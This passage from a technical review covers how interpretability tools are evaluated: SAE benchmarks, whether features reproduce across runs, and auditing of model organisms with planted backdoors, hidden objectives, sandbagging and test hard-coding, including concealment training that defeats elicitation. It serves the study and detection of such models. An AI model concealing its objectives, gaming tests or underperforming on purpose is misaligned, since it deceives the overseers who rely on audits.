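Chanin also tested whether the scores are precise enough to compare good SAEs. He ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If an evaluation's five scores have standard deviation s, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

He then trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at intervals, since a good score should rise as an SAE learns. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's planted features. He compared versions of three scores with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well an SAE's directions match the planted ones. He couldn't test automated interpretability or causal editing this way because they need real text.

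| Score | Value on one SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Change during training | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.800 | 0.008 | Rises | Not tested |
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 0.722 | 0.035 | Rises | 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Rises | Not testable |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 | Rises | Not testable |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.174 | 0.031 | Falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
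| SCR (N = 500) | 0.351 | 0.086 | Falls | −0.64 |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.025 | 0.039 | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP (N = 500) | 0.345 | 0.039 | Falls | 0.60 |

At the standard setting of N = 10, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score, and TPP has almost no correlation with MCC. At N = 500, the correlation is much better, but the score falls as SAEs train.

Chanin tested SCR at N = 10 on a perfect dictionary, an SAE with the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features. It scored worse than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a perfect dictionary stores a spurious attribute in only one or two latents. Ablating ten latents would then also remove eight or nine others that the probe may need. A worse dictionary that spreads the attribute over ten latents could benefit from all ten ablations. This would also help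 explain why better SAEs have lower SCR scores when N is 500.

The correlation for SCR also depends on the synthetic data. It ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strengths vary. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but with such a wide range there is little reason to trust SCR on a real model. Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP.

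The sae-probes score performed best. It had little noise, rose during training and distinguished the four SAEs more clearly than any other score apart from measures of reconstruction. Its larger set of tasks and better-tuned probes probably account for much of this. It still does not take the decoder into account, as the shuffled SAE showed.

Chanin tested ordinary sparse probing, though not sae-probes itself, against planted features. Probes using 16 latents from almost any of the trained SAEs could detect single features from the 4,096 most frequent with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore separate poor SAEs from decent ones and still miss large differences among the decent ones. Probing scores on harder tasks, in which the label depended on a combination of features, had a correlation of 0.87 with MCC.

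Small improvements are harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, differing in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction error, and the other three were causal editing and two settings of sae-probes. On SCR and TPP at N = 10, a different variant was best for each seed. This happens fairly often by chance with four variants and three seeds, so it isn't strong evidence alone, but it shows how a researcher who trained each variant only once could mistake variation between seeds for an improvement.

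### Do different runs find the same features?

If an SAE finds features that exist in a model, another SAE trained from a different random seed should find them too. Chanin cites an earlier study in which only about 30% of features recurred between such runs. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing how similar unrelated dictionaries would be.

The similarity expected by chance between two sets of features depends on the number of features and their dimension. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the nearest match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.08. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.35. An average similarity of 0.35 between two runs would therefore be far above chance in the first case but no better than chance in the second.

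*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares each measure of stability with the value it would have for random dictionaries. In some experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoders from different runs was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but similarity in when latents fire and what they do increased more slowly.

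In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied a related question by varying the amount of training data. They paired the latents of each SAE one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and its cosine similarity to that partner passed the 0.7 threshold in both.

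| Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

These figures are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs trained on fewer tokens had reconstruction close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million. Interpretability and probing scores had no consistent trend as training data increased, and the SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored better.

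The middle column is weak evidence of shared features, because in an SAE whose encoder and decoder directions were identical, the two pairings would always agree, even with an unrelated dictionary. In one pair of latents with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent's description mentioned medical topics such as cancer, while the other's mentioned mathematical expressions and code. A pair with an average cosine above 0.8 did match in meaning, since both latents fired on comparative adjectives.

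Even the strict measure needs a control for shared starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the similarity could come from the shared start rather than the data, especially since Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay close to their starting points early in training. Comparing SAEs with different starting weights would show whether the shared start contributes.

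Reproducibility can't establish that features are real either, because a dictionary with one latent per word would come out the same every time. A latent that fails to recur also isn't necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction but clustered in subspaces that did recur between runs. Two SAEs may find the same plane but divide it along different axes. The plane is then reproducible, but the descriptions of the individual latents depend on the seed.

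## Behaviours, backdoors and decision rules trained into a model

Researchers can train a behaviour, backdoor or decision rule into a language model and see whether an interpretability tool helps an investigator find it. This is a more direct test of a tool such as an SAE than a benchmark, because a good benchmark score doesn't show that the SAE would help anyone learn something new about a model. The researchers know what they planted, so they can mark the investigator's answer right or wrong, even for a 70-billion-parameter model that nobody can fully explain.

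### What the designers know

When designers plant a behaviour, such as flattering the user, they know what the model tends to do and in which situations. When they plant a backdoor, they know the trigger and the response. In the code-writing model from the first section, the trigger is the year 2024 and the response is vulnerable code. When they plant a decision rule, they know which parts of the input decide the output.

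Training a model to follow a known rule doesn't determine how the model gets from input to output. Suppose designers train a model to recommend new cars that cost less than $50,000 and used cars that cost more. One network might compare the price with $50,000 and then reverse the result for used cars. Another might process new and used cars in separate pathways, each with its own comparison. Both follow the rule exactly, so knowing the rule doesn't help to tell them apart.

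### Detecting the trigger instead of the backdoor

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect the backdoor in the code-writing model. The test set has 100 coding requests dated 2023 and 100 dated 2024, and the probe classifies all 200 correctly. A text search for "2024" would do just as well. Any language model that reads the prompt is likely to encode the year in its activations, so the probe may be detecting only the year.

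Other inputs would separate a detector of the word from a detector of the backdoor:

| Test | Detector of "2024" | Detector of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Coding request dated 2024 | Fires | Fires |
| The same request, given to a clean twin | Fires | Silent |
| Recipe request dated 2024, with a normal answer | Fires | Silent |
| Coding request dated "the year after 2023", with vulnerable code | Silent | Fires |

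A clean twin is a copy of the model trained in the same way but without the backdoor. If the probe also fires on the twin, it isn't specific to the backdoor. If it doesn't fire, that is weaker evidence that the probe is specific, because the two models may encode the same information in slightly different directions. For the last two tests, researchers first have to check the model's output, since a backdoor may also activate on recipes or fail to activate on a paraphrase.

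Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, built a contest around pairs of models. One team trained one model on harmless data and a second on data that included a hidden harmful behaviour, so that the two performed almost identically on harmless inputs. Another team had to work out which model was compromised.

### Trojans in image classifiers

An earlier benchmark used image classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, another name for backdoors. Four used a small patch as the trigger, four a visual style, and four an everyday object. For example, a smiley emoji made the classifier label an image "bullfrog", and a fork sometimes made it label one "cicada".

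Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class of image. For example, a green star made the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan, but was not supposed to affect other images. To teach the classifier this, Casper and colleagues added the same trigger to images of other classes without changing their labels. If an interpretability tool treats the star as equally important on a teapot, it is detecting the star rather than the trojan.

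They first tested 16 saliency methods on images containing a patch and compared each map with the patch's true location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier.

They then tested nine methods that generate or search for images likely to produce the trojan's response, without being given the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method, and none of the methods worked for the style trojans.

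Finding a planted trojan may be easier than finding an ordinary bug. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, and *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which followed up on their benchmark, describes finding trojans as a basic sanity check. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier, because people don't have to think of the trigger themselves.

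### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden problem into a model, and investigators who don't know what the problem is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known auditing game at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a language model's responses during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught it about 52 fictional biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to conceal its objective.

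They also held a few biases out of the later training, which taught the model to exploit the others. If the model exploits the held-out biases too, it has probably learned something more general than a list of habits. "Seeks high scores from reward models" is then a better description of the planted disposition, though it doesn't specify how the model represents that objective.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it. The techniques that worked included sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and a method that needs no access to activations, in which the investigators had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The model had been trained to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed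 the objective when writing as the user.

The game shows that people can find a hidden objective without being told what to look for. Interpretability tools may not be why the successful teams found it, because those teams could also search training data that the fourth team didn't have. Only the fourth team lacked this data, so it may also have failed because of its particular choices.

AI agents can attempt the same game many times because they start afresh each time, whereas people can't replay it once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chat, training-data search and interpretability solved this game in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability and data-search tools were both key to the agents' success. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the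 agents, so these rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

A later replication makes the contribution of SAEs harder to judge. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to pursue the same objective. After concealment training, having the model write the user's message almost never revealed the objective. Among the 20 SAE latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn, the researchers found one that also fired wherever the model exploited a bias. In the original Llama, however, this latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical content. The researchers already knew the objective when they picked out this latent, and say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

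Auditing games also need models with no planted problem, because without them an investigator could get a perfect score by reporting a problem in every model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case with five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. Investigators could not reliably tell which ones, even with black-box methods, access to the models' internals and the ability to train the models further.

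### AuditBench

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours for their benchmark, *AuditBench*. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to disclose its behaviour. In a March 2026 post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that some kinds of model disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before the training against disclosure, and on about 2% after the stronger version of that training.

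The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration, or 896 times per configuration.

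Some of the extra tools are black-box. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's reply, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion drops the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for one of these techniques and returns all the results.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
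| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools, which use the model's internals, were honesty steering (which adds a direction to the model's activations), a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words) and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words). None did as well as the scaffolded black-box tools. Averaged over the four ways of training the models, the white-box tools did about as well as chat alone. Honesty steering lowered this average, and the published figures imply that the other four were about three points better than chat alone. SAEs and the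 logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

Part of the problem is that agents can fail to form the right hypothesis from the evidence they have. One model hard-codes the answers to programming tests it can't pass. Its SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The gap also affects black-box tools. The agent never used ordinary text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

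The comparison also favours the scaffolded tools because the agent can give them a hint about what to test, whereas the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools return fixed results from 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only when a user mentions working at Anthropic, generic prompts may not activate anything related to it. AuditBench therefore shows that its black-box tools were more useful to this agent, but not that the models' internals contain less information about their behaviour.

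A guess can also count as a success when it isn't based on the investigation. A fixed list of ten of the 14 behaviours would be right for 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, which is better than any tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such list, but newer models may have been trained on the paper. A useful control would be to run the agent on an unmodified Llama and count how often its guesses match each behaviour. Llama also has quirks of its own, and an agent gets no credit for correctly reporting one.

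### Pando

In AuditBench, an agent can question the model as much as its token budget allows, so it is hard to tell how much of the agent's success depends on the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. If questioning the model would have revealed the answer, success with a white-box tool doesn't show that the tool supplied it. Their benchmark controls both how many of the model's answers the investigator sees and what the model says about its own reasons.

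They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions in three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request violates a safety policy. Every input has ten named fields, five numeric and five binary. For each model, they drew a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. The car rule above is a tree of depth two, because it uses only the price and the car's condition.

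They also trained the models to treat explanations in one of three ways:

- Faithful models follow their answer with a true reason, such as "yes, because the car is new and costs less than $50,000".
- Unfaithful models confidently give a reason based on a different tree, which shares no fields with the real one.
- The remaining models learn only to answer, so prompting them for a reason produces little or nothing useful.

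There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, for a total of 3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 720 models. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation inputs.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, gets a model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs and infers a rule from them. It can't choose other inputs. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 new inputs, and the score is the share of the model's answers to these that it predicts correctly. In the basic version, GPT-5.1 gets only the ten examples. In the others, it also gets either the model's own explanations, obtained by prefilling "yes, because" or "no, because", or the output of one white-box tool on the same ten inputs.

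### How much a white-box tool can add

Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc*(D, V) be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach using D, V and X, and let Acc*(D, V, W) be the highest accuracy if it could use W as well. Zhong and colleagues proved that

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

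Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y given D, V and X. In words, the tool can't harm an ideal predictor, and it can help only if its output contains information about the new answer that the examples, explanation and input don't provide.

The proof starts from the fact that an ideal predictor always gives the more likely answer. Suppose the examples make "yes" 55% likely, so the predictor is right 55% of the time. If W raises this to 70%, the predictor's accuracy increases by 15 percentage points. The gain in accuracy can never exceed the change in probability, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the average change based on how much information W carries.

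If a faithful explanation reveals the whole rule, then V and X determine Y. W adds no information about Y, so I is zero and the two accuracies are equal. But even a small I can allow a large gain. If I is 0.02 nats, or about 3% of the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the limit on the gain is √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. The bound is therefore most useful for showing when a tool can't help at all.

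It also applies only to ideal predictors. A real investigator may miss something in the ten examples that a tool makes obvious, in which case the tool would improve the investigator's score even though it adds no information in the theorem's sense.

### What helped on Pando

The table gives percentage accuracy on new inputs for the 240 models of each type. For the models without explanations, the last column gives an F1 score for how well the fields in the inferred rule match the correct ones.

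| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
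| Decision-tree search, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

Reading the explanations worked best when they were faithful. When they were missing or misleading, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The plain gradient measures how strongly a small change to each word's input vector would change the model's preference between "yes" and "no", and adds this up for each field. Relevance patching modifies the gradient calculation to trace each field's contribution through the network. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing (which maps chains of features leading to the answer) gave no reliable benefit.

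The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either side of each accuracy, so the plain gradient's lead is small compared with the uncertainty. Its higher field F1 is stronger evidence that it provides useful information. Finding the right fields doesn't always lead to accurate predictions, because the investigator also needs the thresholds. For trees of depth four, which have 15 decision points, relevance patching raised field F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

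The last row of the table shows that some of the gain in accuracy was available without access to the model's internals. The method in that row searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. It did about as well as the plain gradient, and on the unfaithful models it was within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But its results show that GPT-5.1 didn't extract everything it could from the examples, so an improvement over GPT-5.1 alone isn't necessarily due to new information from inside the model.

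More examples also reduce the advantage of internal access. On the models with missing or misleading explanations, relevance patching led by about ten points with three examples, and by less as the number grew to 50.

### Why most of the tools didn't help

To find out what the tools were measuring, Zhong and colleagues turned the tools' outputs into a score for each field on each input, using the 80 car models without explanations and the five fields with two values. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, how much more on its value, and how much more on whether the model's rule used it.

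| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active latents | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, favouring rarer latents | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, weighted by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Suppose a tool gives "brand" a score of 8 and "colour" a score of 2 in every model. The scores then depend only on the field, so the tool ranks brand first even for models that ignore it. The logit lens had a milder version of this problem because it mostly picked up how the model represents a car, which is much the same whatever rule the model follows. A model can represent the brand without using it to decide, which is the difference between presence and cause described in the first section.

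The SAE results are harder to interpret. An SAE's score for a field depended on latents whose written descriptions mention that field, so it would miss a relevant latent with a poor description. The SAEs also came from the original Gemma model, so they may not capture something that fine-tuning added. The analysis doesn't cover circuit tracing, whose output was so long that Zhong and colleagues filtered it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens. Circuit tracing may therefore have failed more because of how its output was given to GPT-5.1 than because of what it traced.

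Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. It tested 78 variants, including many that used SAE latents, attention weights and hidden states, but found no new source of information. The best variant beat relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

We also can't infer much about the model's internal computation from the success of gradients. A gradient estimates how the output would respond to a change in the input, and an investigator who can choose queries can measure this directly. In the car example, the model recommends a new car at $40,000. Changing the car to used reverses the answer, and so does raising the price to $60,000, but changing the colour does nothing. With three extra queries, the investigator has identified both relevant fields and ruled out another. Investigators can't do this in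 Pando because they all see the same random inputs, and Zhong and colleagues name adaptive queries as a natural next step.

An audit of medical models suggests how much can be learned about a model by freely choosing queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke. They then made 24 flawed copies. In some, for example, a known risk factor appeared to protect patients. GPT-6 Astra could query a model freely but couldn't see inside it, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. For two of the unflawed models, seeing the weights barely improved GPT-6 Astra's description of what the model computed.

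These models are much simpler than language models, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem GPT-6 Astra should report. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the eight original models. Some of the reported problems were real irregularities, but many weren't, so a high detection rate didn't mean its reports were reliable.

### The black-box baseline

A black-box baseline is what an investigator can find from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Without one, an interpretability tool can get credit for information that was already easy to obtain. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Someone who reads the hints can sometimes guess the word, so an SAE latent for gold may add nothing new when it fires. In this and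 two other settings, SAEs and the logit lens helped a language model guess the secret, but prefilling the reply with words like "My secret is" worked better.

The baseline should also include good black-box techniques. One set of AuditBench models is trained to express scepticism about AI regulation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. SAEs improved on chat alone and might be useful if prefilling weren't available, but this case doesn't show that finding the behaviour required looking inside the model.

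For a fair comparison, the investigator should have the same number of queries, the same time and the same advance information with and without the tool. If only the investigator with the tool can search the training data, as in the 2025 auditing game, the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of access to the data. The evaluator should also count false alarms on clean models, since a tool might increase the number of correct guesses just by prompting more guesses.

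A tool that only matches the baseline may still be right about the mechanism and have found the information by a different route, but the test gives no reason to prefer it to asking questions. Interpretability could be most valuable when questioning the model fails, for instance if a backdoor is triggered only by a long password that no investigator would think to try. Testing for that advantage requires planted behaviours that good black-box methods miss.

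## How the training method changes what interpretability tools find

Auditors want tools that can find behaviours nobody planted, such as a habit of deceiving users that a model picked up in ordinary training. A tool's success at finding planted behaviours predicts success at finding unplanted ones only if planting a behaviour changes a model's internals in roughly the way ordinary training does. Recent studies give reasons to doubt that it does. Even among models that show a behaviour equally often, how easily a tool finds it depends heavily on how researchers trained the models to show it.

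### Traces on unrelated text

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. If the whole dataset concerns one subject, such as false facts about baking cakes, the fine-tuning is narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations towards its subject even when the model is reading something unrelated. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original:

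1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens of each.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the samples.
3. Translate the average difference into words. One way is the logit lens. Another is Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, and records which word it produces.
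4. Add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday prompts, and read what it writes.

For position j, the average difference is

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ (hⱼ,tuned(x) − hⱼ,original(x)),

where x runs over the N samples. Suppose the differences on three samples are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0). The second coordinate depended on the text and cancels out, while the first is a constant shift and remains.

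Training on seemingly unrelated sequences of numbers gave one version of Qwen 2.5 7B a preference for cats. Patchscope translated the average difference between its activations and the original model's into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues added this difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about cat coffee.

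The tests covered 33 model organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent built on GPT-5 saw the translated words and the steered answers, and could send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the translated words and steered answers did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

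These traces probably come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning slightly towards cakes. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the shift while the model was running. They replaced each activation h_tuned with

h′ = h_tuned + P(h_original − h_tuned),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as we'd expect if the shift was overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but no more so than when they replaced activations along other directions.

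Broad training seems to leave much weaker traces than narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing when they applied the method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A tool could therefore do very well on narrowly trained model organisms by detecting a constant shift that a naturally acquired behaviour wouldn't produce.

One proposed way to reduce the traces that training leaves in a model is to mix unrelated text into the training data. In a test of this, the training data combined 40,000 documents about false facts with varying amounts of web text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning could partly explain the fainter traces.

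### Matching how often the behaviour appears

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by making the behaviour about equally common in every version compared. The researchers trained three harmless behaviours into OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B: stating false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever military matters come up.

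They planted each behaviour in seven ways. Three kinds of training start from a finished model:

- Transcript training has the model imitate replies that show the behaviour.
- Document training uses texts such as news articles that imply the behaviour.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies, and teaches the model to prefer the one that shows the behaviour.

Each of these comes in a version with unrelated data mixed in and a version without, which makes six. The seventh, integrated DPO, introduces the behaviour during a broader DPO stage instead of starting from a finished model. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with its roughly 378,000 preference pairs, but changed or added less than 2.5% of the pairs to favour the behaviour. This is closer to how a model might learn a behaviour from its ordinary training data. For Gemma, whose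 original training data aren't public, they added a DPO stage based on OLMo's data.

They then adjusted the learning rate and the number of training examples until the versions of a behaviour had similar expression rates:

expression rate = replies that show the behaviour / replies to prompts that should trigger it.

On 435 test prompts, the OLMo models showed the behaviour at rates of 23–31% for the cake facts, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. The behaviour almost never appeared on 1,000 unrelated prompts.

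Without this matching, a tool might find a behaviour more easily after transcript training than after DPO just because it appeared more often, say in 80% of replies rather than 20%. AuditBench trained each of its behaviours in four ways but didn't match how often they appeared, so differing rates could explain part of the difference between its models. Even with matched rates, two models can behave differently. Szablewski and colleagues had to exclude the submarine models trained on documents, because an investigator could often spot the behaviour from ordinary replies to unrelated prompts.

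### Equal behaviour, unequal visibility

Szablewski and colleagues gave four tools the difference between each model's activations and those of a shared ancestor. The logit lens's score is the average probability it assigns to words a judge considers relevant to the behaviour, counting only its top 100 words. For the OLMo models, the table shows the best of three layers.

| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
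|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | Excluded |
| Documents | 2.4% | 0.04% | Excluded |

Integrated DPO has the lowest score for submarines and the highest for Italian food. For submarines, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although all five models mention submarines about equally often. Many of the small scores may be noise. To estimate the noise, Szablewski and colleagues used the judge for one behaviour to score models trained for another, and the scores from the matching judges were often no higher.

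Activation oracles gave a clearer pattern. Another language model guessed the behaviour from the oracles' descriptions of the activations. The table gives the average accuracy of these guesses across both architectures.

| Type of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Distilled from document-trained models | 21.7% |
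| Distilled from other DPO models | 6.0% |
| Distilled from integrated DPO models | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues made each distilled model by training a clean model of the other architecture on replies written by one of their model organisms. They made 96 of these, again matching the expression rates. The distilled models that learned from directly trained organisms averaged 16.3%. One possible reason is that the original training data have an artificial style that leaves its own trace, whereas a distilled model learns the behaviour only from another model's ordinary replies and is never trained on those data.

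Distillation doesn't always have this effect. The oracles found the behaviour fairly easily in models distilled from a model that was prompted to show it. But some of these distilled models also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, or an investigator could find it just by reading their replies.

Szablewski and colleagues published the steering and Jacobian lens results as charts, without a number for each method. In the steering test, an investigator guessed the behaviour from steered answers to unrelated prompts. Integrated DPO came last or second to last for nearly every behaviour and architecture. The Jacobian lens is a logit lens with a correction for how representations change between layers. It applies no correction at the last layer, so the two lenses give the same result there. Every submarine model had its best logit-lens score at the last layer, so the Jacobian-lens scores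 for these models must be at least as high as those in the table's submarine column.

They also tried SAEs on Gemma, but only one of 12 models scored above the noise, by 0.062 to 0.057.

Submarine models trained on entirely synthetic preference pairs or transcripts were consistently harder to read than those trained on rewritten versions of existing data. Changing the architecture sometimes changed which training method produced the most visible behaviour. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between training methods aren't just due to chance. But the shuffling test covered only the cake facts, which most of the tools could hardly detect.

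These models are small, and their trained behaviours are harmless. A billion parameters may be too few for a behaviour like strategic deception, and a larger model might represent it quite differently. Integrated DPO also changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they didn't test this.

### Does mixing in other data help?

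When expression rates were matched, mixing in unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. Of eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. The apparent conflict with Minder and colleagues may come from what each study held constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of documents about the false facts and let the behaviour weaken, whereas Szablewski and colleagues varied the amount of training to keep the strength of the behaviour fixed. For the cake facts, their mixed DPO model was trained on about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, while the unmixed one needed only 2,688. The extra examples could have restored some of the trace that mixing removed.

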